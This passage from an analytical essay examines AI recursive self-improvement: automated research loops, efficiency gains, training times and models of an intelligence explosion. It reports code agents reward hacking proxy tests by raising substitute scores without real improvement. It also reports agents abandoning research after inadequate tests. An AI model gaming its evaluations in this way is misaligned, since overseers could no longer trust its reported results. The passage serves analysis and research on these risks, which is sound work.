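The system also had an internal test, which it could use without submitting an entry. In the third round, the internal score rose from 0.84 to 0.93, mostly because the agents had found ways to improve on equation puzzles, the model's weakest area. The leaderboard score rose by only 0.01. In the fourth round, the system stopped trying to maximise the internal score and looked for changes that might help on the leaderboard even if they lowered the internal score. The internal score fell to 0.89, and the leaderboard score reached its best value.

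Shi and colleagues seem too generous in calling this discovery rather than optimisation on the grounds that the system changed what it counted as evidence. The main idea was already in the fixed rules written in advance, under which the leaderboard was the authority and a gap between the two scores was a signal. The system did apply those rules well, which many human teams fail to do. The researchers acknowledge that they ran the experiment once, on one model and one benchmark. They also ran the system on models with 120 and 550 billion weights, where they had no human result to compare it with.

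### From small models to large ones

Most proposals in these loops fail, so the rate of improvement depends on how long each failed attempt takes. If Karpathy's agent kept 20 changes out of 700, each success took about 35 attempts, or about three hours of training at five minutes per attempt. If each attempt took a day, each success would take more than a month.

Noise makes this worse, because two training runs with the same recipe and different random starts give slightly different scores. To detect an improvement of size $\delta$ reliably when scores vary by a standard deviation $\sigma$, an experimenter needs about $16(\sigma/\delta)^2$ runs of each version. For an improvement half the size of the noise, that is 64 runs of each recipe. Done one after another, the 128 runs take about 11 hours at five minutes each, or about four months at a day each. Shi and colleagues write that their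 loop is reliable at the scale of GPT-2 because repeating a run takes little compute, while at 30 billion weights each repeat is a full training run.

One remedy is to search on small models and use the winning changes on a large one, although the best recipe for a short run can be the wrong one for a long run. Suppose that after $t$ periods of five minutes, one recipe has a loss of $2.0 + 1.0/\sqrt{t}$ and another has $1.9 + 1.3/\sqrt{t}$. After one period the first has the lower loss, 3.0 against 3.2, so the agent rejects the second. The losses would be equal after nine periods, or 45 minutes, and after 100 periods the second recipe would have the lower loss, 2.03 against 2.10.

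A change that helps a small model may also fail to help a large one because of the difference in size. The best learning rate usually changes with the width of a network, and a large model spread over thousands of processors loses time to communication that a small one doesn't need. Karpathy's changes also helped a network with twice as many layers, which is encouraging, but the model in the running example has about 8,000 times as many weights as the smallest GPT-2. AlphaEvolve's faster routine avoids this problem because engineers can time it on the matrices that Gemini uses.

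### Which of these loops are recursive

A loop is recursive in the stricter sense if the changes it keeps affect how it produces later changes. Several of the experiments improve something related to AI but don't meet this definition.

| Experiment | What improves | What proposes the next change | Recursive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The agent's code | The improved agent | Yes, with a fixed model and search process |
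| Hyperagents | The agent's code and its improving procedure | The improved agent | Yes, with a fixed model and evaluation |
| AIDE² | The inner research agent | A separate outer agent | Not on the published accounts |
| AlphaEvolve | Google's software, including Gemini's training code | Gemini | Weakly, through later Gemini models |
| Karpathy's autoresearch | A small GPT's training code | An unchanged coding agent | No |
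| Anthropic's task | Code that trains a small model | The model under test | No |
| A-Evolve-Training | A 30-billion-weight model and the search plan | Unchanged agents with a new plan | Only the search plan |

Karpathy's small GPT, for example, gets better but can't do research, so every new idea still comes from the same commercial model. This is ordinary optimisation with an unusually well-informed source of proposals. AIDE² is closer to a recursive loop because it improves a research agent. The loop would be recursive if the improved inner agent took over the outer agent's job.

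AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini and shortens Gemini's training, so its work can feed back into its own improvement. DeepMind's researchers described the gains as moderate and said the feedback takes months. Saving 1% in each of ten generations would shorten training by about 10%, which is useful but far from an intelligence explosion.

The two clearly recursive systems never change the model's weights. Zhang and colleagues wrote that their agents could in principle rewrite the code that trains the model, but left this to future work because of the cost. Until an agent does this, a scaffold can only make better use of the ability the model gained in training.

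### The need for a cheap and honest score

Besides taking little compute, a score must be reliable. Suppose 20 of 700 proposed changes really help, and the test wrongly accepts 5% of the other 680. The loop will then keep 34 useless changes and at most 20 useful ones. Repeating the tests makes random errors of this kind rarer, but it doesn't make cheating rarer, because an agent that has found a flaw in the test can exploit it every time.

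*Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* studied this in thousands of attempts by three leading models to speed up code and improve algorithms. The agents could see only a substitute for the real tests, and a central failure was that they improved their scores on the substitute without improving real performance. To prevent this in an automated researcher described on its Alignment Science Blog, Anthropic removed exploitable patterns from the data and reported results only on questions held back from the search.

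All these loops therefore rely on an evaluator that people designed and the system can't alter. Schmid argues in *Recursive Self-Improvement* that open-ended self-improvement would require the system to make its own tests harder without learning to cheat on them, and that there is little public evidence of this. A researcher told Der Spiegel (2026) that without a way to tell good results from bad, the loop may stop after its first round.

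### Research questions without an automatic score

Much of AI research has no such judge, because part of the work is deciding what would count as a good answer. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question concerned the personas that language models adopt and how well people can control them. The other was how to detect when new data differs from what a model for tabular data can handle. The agent had six days, \$3,000 to spend on model use, and additional processors for experiments. The original authors then graded its papers as they would a conference submission.

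The agents did all the engineering themselves. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Nine of the 11 collaborators who made predictions had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. The papers were still clear rejections, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agents began with reasonable ideas, similar to the researchers' own first ideas, but abandoned them after tests too small to show whether they worked. In the first project, the agent planned 42 hours of exploration but stopped after five. In the second, the agent tried several ways to detect changed data, found that they failed, and concluded that no method could work. Both agents finished with more than half of their \$3,000 unspent.

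The agents sent their drafts to AI reviewers, which raised many of the same objections as the human experts, and their own reviewer never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding qualifications and narrowing their claims, but never started again with a new approach. A system can learn from a score that a paper is bad without learning what to do instead. This hardly matters in Karpathy's loop, because the agent can try another change five minutes later.

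The researchers also asked a stronger model, Claude Fable 5, to rewrite the scaffold after the first trial runs. It made sweeping changes based on single examples, and none seemed to address the main problems. The Darwin Gödel Machine does this kind of rewriting well, but Fable 5 didn't have the 200 graded tasks that show the Darwin Gödel Machine which changes help.

The study is small, and the graders knew that an AI had written the papers. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. But they saw most of the same failures when they repeated the second project with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own scaffold, although that agent spent its money too fast instead of too slowly. They don't claim that the result rules out rapid automation of AI development, since nobody knows how much of the work at leading laboratories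 is open-ended research and how much is steadily improving a known score.

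## What efficiency records, laboratory reports and retraining times show

People have been improving training recipes for more than a decade, mostly through the kind of open-ended research that the agents in the NeurIPS experiment failed at. These improvements give a rough idea of how much a system could gain by designing a better recipe for its successor.

### The compute needed to reach a fixed score

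Researchers usually judge a recipe by its algorithmic efficiency, meaning how few arithmetic operations (how little compute) it needs to train a model to a given score. If the old recipe needs $C$ operations and the new one needs $C/f$, the compute-equivalent gain is $f$. A standard example is AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012. By 2019, engineers could reach AlexNet's accuracy with one forty-fourth of the operations, a gain of about 1.7 times a year, according to research cited in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025).

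Estimates for language models are higher. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) compared hundreds of models and estimated that training efficiency roughly tripled each year, a gain of about 22,000 times between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a model that takes 90 days to train today could be matched in 30 days with next year's recipe and in 10 days with the following year's, on the same computers. A company could also train for the full 90 days and get a better model.

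An estimate from December 2025 put the efficiency gain at about 6 times a year, with a range from 1, which would mean no progress, to 50. In February 2026 Anson Ho, the lead author of the 2024 study, gave 10 as his best guess in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, with an 80% chance that the value was between 2 and 50. His figure includes the fine-tuning that follows the first round of training. After a year, the 90-day run would take 45 days if the gain were 2 times and less than two days if it were 50.

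The range is so wide partly because companies seldom disclose how much compute they used, and because models soon get nearly full marks on any benchmark, so no single score covers a long period. One method is to find models that reached the same score in successive years and draw a line through them. The line often has only a handful of points, and the method has occasionally produced absurd results, such as gains of 30,000 times a year. The other method is to fit a statistical model to many systems at once, but the result depends on the assumptions. Ho's 2024 study assumed that all laboratories had equally good software at any given time, which he now calls clearly false. A critic calculated that the true rate might be as much as nine times slower.

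Several well-known sources agree on efficiency gains of 3 to 4 times a year, but *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that they agree by coincidence. Two of the three figures it discusses are for the compute used in training, and the third is for the cost of running a finished model. That cost fell mostly because developers trained models to imitate better ones.

Direct comparisons of two models avoid some of these problems. For example, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 but scores much higher on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. From this, Ho calculated a 2- to 5-fold gain per year. It therefore seems fair to describe the gain as several-fold a year, and any more exact figure is doubtful.

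### How the gains depend on scale

A gain of 10 times a year would compound to a million-fold over the nearly six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3. But their algorithms aren't very different, so it is puzzling where such a gain could have come from.

Gundlach and colleagues ran experiments to find the source of the efficiency gains. They started with a small modern Transformer, the architecture behind nearly all language models, and varied one component at a time to measure how much compute each choice saved. Most improvements reduced compute by less than a factor of 2, and their effects overlapped. The researchers also compared the modern Transformer with an LSTM, an older architecture that reads text one token at a time and carries a running memory forward. Multiplying the separate savings predicts that the Transformer needs 21.7 times less compute than the LSTM, but the measured difference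 was 7.9 times. Even with generous allowances for better data and other changes they didn't test, the total gain was about 76-fold, nearly 300 times smaller than the 22,000-fold gain in Ho's study.

In a comparison of LSTMs and Transformers of several sizes, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach an easy target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. So the gain from the newer architecture grows with the amount of compute.

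A made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose that a model's error, above some unavoidable minimum, falls as $C^{-0.075}$ with the old architecture and as $C^{-0.1}$ with the new one, in units that make the two equal at $C = 1$. The new architecture then needs only $C^{0.75}$ operations to match what the old one achieves with $C$, so its gain is

$$f(C) = \frac{C}{C^{0.75}} = C^{0.25}.$$

At $C = 1$ the architectures perform equally well. With 10,000 times as much compute the gain is 10, and with 100 million times as much it is 100.

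Gundlach and colleagues extended their measured curves to the compute of a typical notable model in 2023. At that scale, the switch from the LSTM to the Transformer accounts for a 352-fold efficiency gain. A better division of compute between weights and training text accounts for another factor of 3.7. Researchers had at first recommended spending most extra compute on more weights, but in 2022 a DeepMind team found that weights and training text should grow in equal proportion. All the other changes together contribute a factor of 2.6. The three factors multiply to about 3,360, which leaves a factor of 6.5 unexplained.

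The largest LSTM in the experiments had about 20 million weights, and Ho points out in his article for Epoch AI that the study extrapolates its results over roughly five orders of magnitude of compute. A better-tuned LSTM might also have done better at large scale. The 2024 study looked for gains that grow with scale and found them negligible. That is weaker evidence against such gains than it seems, because later models generally also used more compute, which makes it hard to tell from historical data whether a gain came from new ideas or from larger scale. Overall, the experiments seem more convincing on the direction of the effect than on its size.

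If the effect is real, a company can appear to make rapid algorithmic progress without changing its algorithm, by training the same type of Transformer with more chips each year. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of a Transformer that uses only some of its weights for each token. Its efficiency gain over the LSTM grows by about 63% a year, but its gain over an ordinary Transformer stays at a factor of 2, so by that comparison there is no progress.

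These results give some support to the view that the improvable core of an AI system is its general algorithm. The Transformer is a fairly short piece of code, it helps with text on any subject, and at large scale it may have cut the compute needed by more than 99%. But this reconstruction contains only one change of that size in eleven years. A system that could find only the more common, smaller improvements would soon be making gains that partly duplicate each other.

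An automated researcher that relied on short runs of tiny models might also miss large improvements. According to Ho, the Transformer's measured advantage over the LSTM grew from a factor of 6.3 at $10^{15}$ operations to 26 at $3 \times 10^{16}$. Gundlach and colleagues point out that a new architecture might do worse than the old one at small scale and better at large scale. The automated researcher would reject such an architecture, and would need a good deal of compute to discover the mistake.

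### Better data

Many of the gains that researchers call algorithmic may come from training text. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) took one published model recipe (architecture, optimiser and settings) and one public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025. They trained small models on the combinations of recipe and text and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At $10^{19}$ operations, the newest text gave a gain of 12.0 over the oldest, while the newest recipe gave a gain of 3.7.

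Multiplying these gains would give a factor of 44. But when Patel and Han changed both together, efficiency rose by a factor of 1.57 a year, or only about 15 over the six years. As in the LSTM experiments, improvements that look independent have partly overlapping effects.

Patel and Han warn against concluding that work on architectures hardly mattered. Much of that work made it possible to train larger models, by keeping training stable and within memory limits, and this benefit doesn't appear as a saving in a small experiment. Clean data may also matter more for small models, which have little capacity to spare for useless text, while large models can be trained on worse text and still benefit from the extra quantity.

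Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, extends the argument to reinforcement learning, which began to work well for language models partly because earlier training had made them good enough to solve some problems by luck. A model that never gets a reward has nothing to learn from. Text written by models is another likely source of gains. Ho mentions DistilBERT, a small network trained to imitate a larger one called BERT. It kept 97% of BERT's ability for 3% of the training compute, but BERT had to be trained first.

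So the record favours Karpathy's old claim that the dataset is the source code over a view centred on the learning algorithm. But better data can still come from a general method. The newest collection in Patel and Han's experiment relies on a trained classifier that predicts which pages will improve a model. An AI system could write and test many such filters. It would then be improving the recipe through a compact program, although most of the benefit would come from what the next model learned.

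### What the laboratories report about their own work

An AI system that helps design recipes should speed up this kind of progress. The companies that build the leading models say their models already help, and most of the evidence is the companies' own measurements.

Anthropic reports that its model Claude wrote over 80% of the code it merged in May 2026. It also says that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research in August, up from less than 1% in February. People supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to judge who had led the research. In September, however, the company reported no sustained doubling of its pace of progress that it could attribute to AI.

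OpenAI said in the same month that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern". It defines this as a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct the work and choose the priorities. Over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that the agents completed successfully had needed human intervention.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, collect further figures:

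| Measure | Result | Who measured it |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code merged per engineer per day, 2024 to mid-2026 | About 8 times as many | Anthropic |
| Productivity with Claude Mythos Preview | About 4 times as high | Anthropic's staff, in a survey |
| Productivity of technical workers with AI | 1.4 to 2 times as high | The workers, in a survey by METR, which evaluates AI systems |
| Research decisions on which the model did better than people | 64% in April 2026, up from 50% for models of 2025 | Anthropic |
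| Share of research compute used for AI coding inside the company | 100 times as large after six months | OpenAI |

Researchers can produce eight times as much code without doubling their overall pace. Suppose programming takes half of a researcher's week and becomes eight times as fast. The same week's work then takes $0.5 + 0.5/8 = 0.56$ of a week, so the researcher is only 1.8 times as fast overall. Waiting for experiments to finish would reduce that gain further. The extra code also isn't necessarily useful.

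People are poor judges of their own productivity too. Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold figure very likely too high, and they cite a 2025 study in which AI tools made experienced programmers less productive. The tools have improved greatly since then, so that result is weak evidence of how much they help today. OpenAI's compute figure doesn't rely on people's impressions, but it measures how much compute the company uses for AI coding rather than the resulting benefit.

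### The time and cost of a training run

However quickly AI systems do their part of the research, a new recipe still has to produce new weights. For the model in the running example, with a trillion weights and 15 trillion tokens, it is easy to work out roughly how long that takes. Running the model takes 2 operations per weight for each token, and training takes about three times as many, which makes 6:

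$$6 \times 10^{12} \times 1.5 \times 10^{13} = 9 \times 10^{25} \text{ operations}.$$

A cluster of 100,000 chips, each sustaining $4 \times 10^{14}$ operations a second, performs $4 \times 10^{19}$ operations a second. It would finish the run in $2.25 \times 10^6$ seconds, or about 26 days. With 10,000 chips, the run would take 260 days.

Besides the number of weights, training time depends on how many of them the model uses for each token and how much text it trains on. A model that uses only a tenth of its weights for each token needs about a tenth of the operations, so the same cluster could train it in less than three days. Companies often train on far more text than is ideal for their training budget, because a smaller model trained on more text is cheaper to run. With 150 trillion tokens, the original model would again take 260 days.

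These figures cover one successful run. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs took 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, and that the rest went to experiments and other training that didn't feed directly into a released model. If the same ratio held for the running example, its experiments would need another 234 days on the same cluster. A company can split the work among several clusters, but it can't always run everything at once, because the results of one experiment often determine the next. The company also has to test the finished model.

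A company can use a more efficient recipe to shorten the training run or to train a better model, but the more it shortens the run, the less the model improves. If a new recipe is four times as efficient, the company can train an equally good model in 6.5 days instead of 26, or train for the full 26 days and get the benefit of four times as much compute. It can also split the gain by training for 13 days and getting the benefit of twice as much compute.

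A new version doesn't always require new weights from scratch. According to SemiAnalysis' *RL environments and RL for science*, OpenAI used the same base model, GPT-4o, for o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series, and for 18 months its gains came from further training, mostly reinforcement learning. Updating existing weights by gradient descent in this way shortens a round of improvement considerably, though the later versions still depend on what the base model can do.

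### Why the length of a round matters

Many mathematical models of an intelligence explosion assume that a system's capability $I$ grows at a rate that depends on its current level. A simple example is $dI/dt = I^2$. Starting from $I = 1$, the solution is

$$I(t) = \frac{1}{1 - t},$$

which is 2 after half a unit of time, 10 after 0.9 units and 100 after 0.99 units. The curve rises towards a vertical asymptote at $t = 1$, so it passes every finite level before then. Mathematicians call this a singularity. Few people expect real capabilities to become infinite, but the model might describe a real explosion well until some limit stopped it.

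Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, showed in 2026 that this behaviour depends on a hidden assumption in the equation that every small improvement immediately helps to produce the next. A real system has to complete a round, for instance by designing and training a successor, before the improvement can contribute to anything. The generation time is the length of that round.

Suppose every round takes four months, so six rounds take two years. If each round squares the system's capability score, a score of 2 becomes 4, then 16, then 256, and reaches about $1.8 \times 10^{19}$ after six rounds. This is far faster than exponential growth, but it has no vertical asymptote, because only finitely many rounds fit into any period and each adds a finite amount.

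Now suppose the first round takes four months, the next takes two, the next takes one, and each later round takes half as long as the one before. The total is

$$4 + 2 + 1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{4} + \dots = 8 \text{ months},$$

however many rounds there are. Six rounds take a little under eight months, and so do six million. The gains can now be quite modest. If each round adds only 1 point to the score, the score still passes every finite level before the eight months are over.

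Rounds that keep getting shorter can still take unlimited total time if they shorten too slowly. If they take $4$, $4/2$, $4/3$, $4/4$ months and so on, their length approaches zero, but ten rounds take 11.7 months, a thousand take 30, and the total eventually exceeds any limit. Under Ord's theorem, growth of this kind has an asymptote exactly when infinitely many rounds take a finite total time and capability rises without bound over those rounds, so larger gains per round can't make up for a generation time that shrinks too slowly.

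It is hard to see how the generation time could approach zero for a trained model, and each improvement loop probably has some minimum length. Training takes weeks, and faster chips take years to develop. Other loops are much faster, since a system can edit its scaffold in seconds and a direct weight edit needs no training run. But Ord expects a fixed model that keeps rewriting its scaffold to run out of improvements, and direct weight edits have so far brought only narrow gains.

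Capability can still grow a great deal when rounds have a minimum length. Suppose rounds shrink from four months to two and then to one, and can't get any shorter. In two years the system completes 20 rounds, compared with 6 at a steady four months. If each round makes it 20% more capable, it ends up about 38 times as capable as at the start, compared with 3 times. Growth would be faster than exponential while the rounds were shrinking and exponential afterwards, until capability reached some ceiling. Ord also stresses that progress could be dangerous even if the growth curve kept its shape. If AI simply made research ten times as fast, society would have to deal with a decade of progress every year.

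This weakens the seed AI argument's premise about time. A program that rewrote its own readable code could in principle finish a round of self-improvement as quickly as it could think, and an expert on that program might well expect an asymptote. But a system that has to train a successor must also wait for the training to finish, unless someone finds a way to produce good weights with hardly any training.

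### Whether the feedback is strong enough

Even without an asymptote, AI progress could keep accelerating if each improvement helped enough with the next. Cunningham and colleagues call acceleration self-sustaining if it continues without growth in outside inputs such as researchers or chips. They estimate that feedback is "not currently strong enough" for this, though it appears to be strengthening.

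Their calculation follows one cycle of the loop. Algorithmic efficiency has roughly tripled each year, and so has the research effort behind it, because new ideas get harder to find. For AI to sustain that pace by itself, each tripling of efficiency must also triple research effort. Tripling efficiency raises a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, by about 7 points, so each point must raise research effort by about 15%. A larger increase would accelerate progress, while a smaller one would slow it unless the company added people or chips.

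To estimate the actual increase, they compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. They assumed that the older model gave researchers no clear benefit and that the newer models gave the fourfold gain reported in Anthropic's survey. Since $4^{1/16} \approx 1.09$, each point added about 9%. An increase of 15% per point would have required about a ninefold gain over the 16 points. If the true gain was only twofold, the upper end of METR's survey, each point added about 4%.

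The conclusion depends heavily on the least certain input, the annual gain in efficiency, which experts can't pin down to within a factor of ten. If the gain is tenfold, Ho's best guess, instead of threefold, and the other inputs stay the same, the threshold falls from 15% to about 7%. That is below 9%, which would change the conclusion. This doesn't show that an acceleration has begun, because Ho's figure also covers fine-tuning, research effort has probably grown faster in recent years too, and the fourfold gain is doubtful.

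An average over 16 points could also hide a recent change. If the benefit had grown from twofold to fourfold over the last four points, each point would have increased it by 19%. Two of the researchers call the calibration "very loose" in a note for METR and say they can't rule out an extended and rapid acceleration. Ord's work is another reason for caution, because the strength of the feedback today doesn't determine its strength many rounds later.

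Cunningham and colleagues also describe an acceleration in only some abilities. AI might become much better at optimising training code, where a computer can check the result, without becoming much better at medicine or law. The loop could then run quickly for a while and stall on the parts of research that AI doesn't help with. That would fit the experiments in which agents did well when they had a score to improve and badly when they had to decide what was worth trying.

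### The case for a fast acceleration

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, are more confident that progress will accelerate, but they consider a later stage. Their report, written for Forethought, which researches the transition to advanced AI, assumes that AI can already replace each human researcher at a company with 30 equally able copies that think 30 times as fast. They hold the company's compute constant and let AI improve only software, in which they include data and fine-tuning as well as algorithms.

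Three quantities determine the result. The initial speed-up, when the automated researchers start work, has a median of 8 and a range from 2 to 32. The remaining room for improvement is between 6 and 16 factors of ten. The return to research, $r$, is the number of times software efficiency doubles when total research input doubles once. With a constant amount of compute, each doubling of efficiency takes longer or shorter than the previous one by a factor of

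$$2^{\,p(1/r - 1)},$$

where $p$ is smaller the more researchers get in each other's way. If $p = 0.5$ and $r$ has their median value of 1.2, each doubling takes about 6% less time than the one before. With $r = 0.8$ it takes 9% more. They allow values of $r$ from 0.4 to 3.6 and put a probability of about 60% on progress accelerating at first.

After many simulations with different values, they estimate about a 60% chance that more than three years of AI progress would happen within one year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten years would. These probabilities apply only if a company fully automates its research and doesn't deliberately slow down. Cunningham and colleagues estimated the feedback from AI that still needs human researchers, so their result doesn't contradict these probabilities.

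Three years of progress corresponds to a thousandfold increase in effective compute, all of which would have to come from software. Gundlach and colleagues found a total gain of less than 100-fold at small scale over more than a decade, but this doesn't rule out a thousandfold increase, because a company with fully automated research would already own very large computers. If such a company were still training LSTMs at the scale of 2023, switching to the Transformer would immediately give it a 352-fold gain without any new chips. Limited compute would stop existing algorithms from gaining more through scale and make new ones harder to test, but it wouldn't stop the company from benefiting from a new one.

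The assumption about experiments is easier to challenge. In Davidson and Houlden's model, additional thought can make up for much of a shortage of compute. Progress would be much slower if a million automated researchers mostly waited for the same clusters to finish their experiments, and attempts to measure how far thought can replace compute have been inconclusive. Improvements also take effect continuously in their main calculation. In a variant where part of the software gains goes to shortening training runs, they report that an acceleration of more than threefold remains likely, but a thirtyfold one does not.

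Data might also slow the process, since companies may need examples of skilled work that nobody has recorded. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) concludes that data would slow an acceleration but probably wouldn't prevent it. Patel and Han are less sure. Most of the collections they tested were different selections from the same archive of web pages, and better filters can improve a fixed archive only so much. They didn't test whether text written by models can replace new human writing, which matters a great deal for a system that would have to produce its successor's training data itself.
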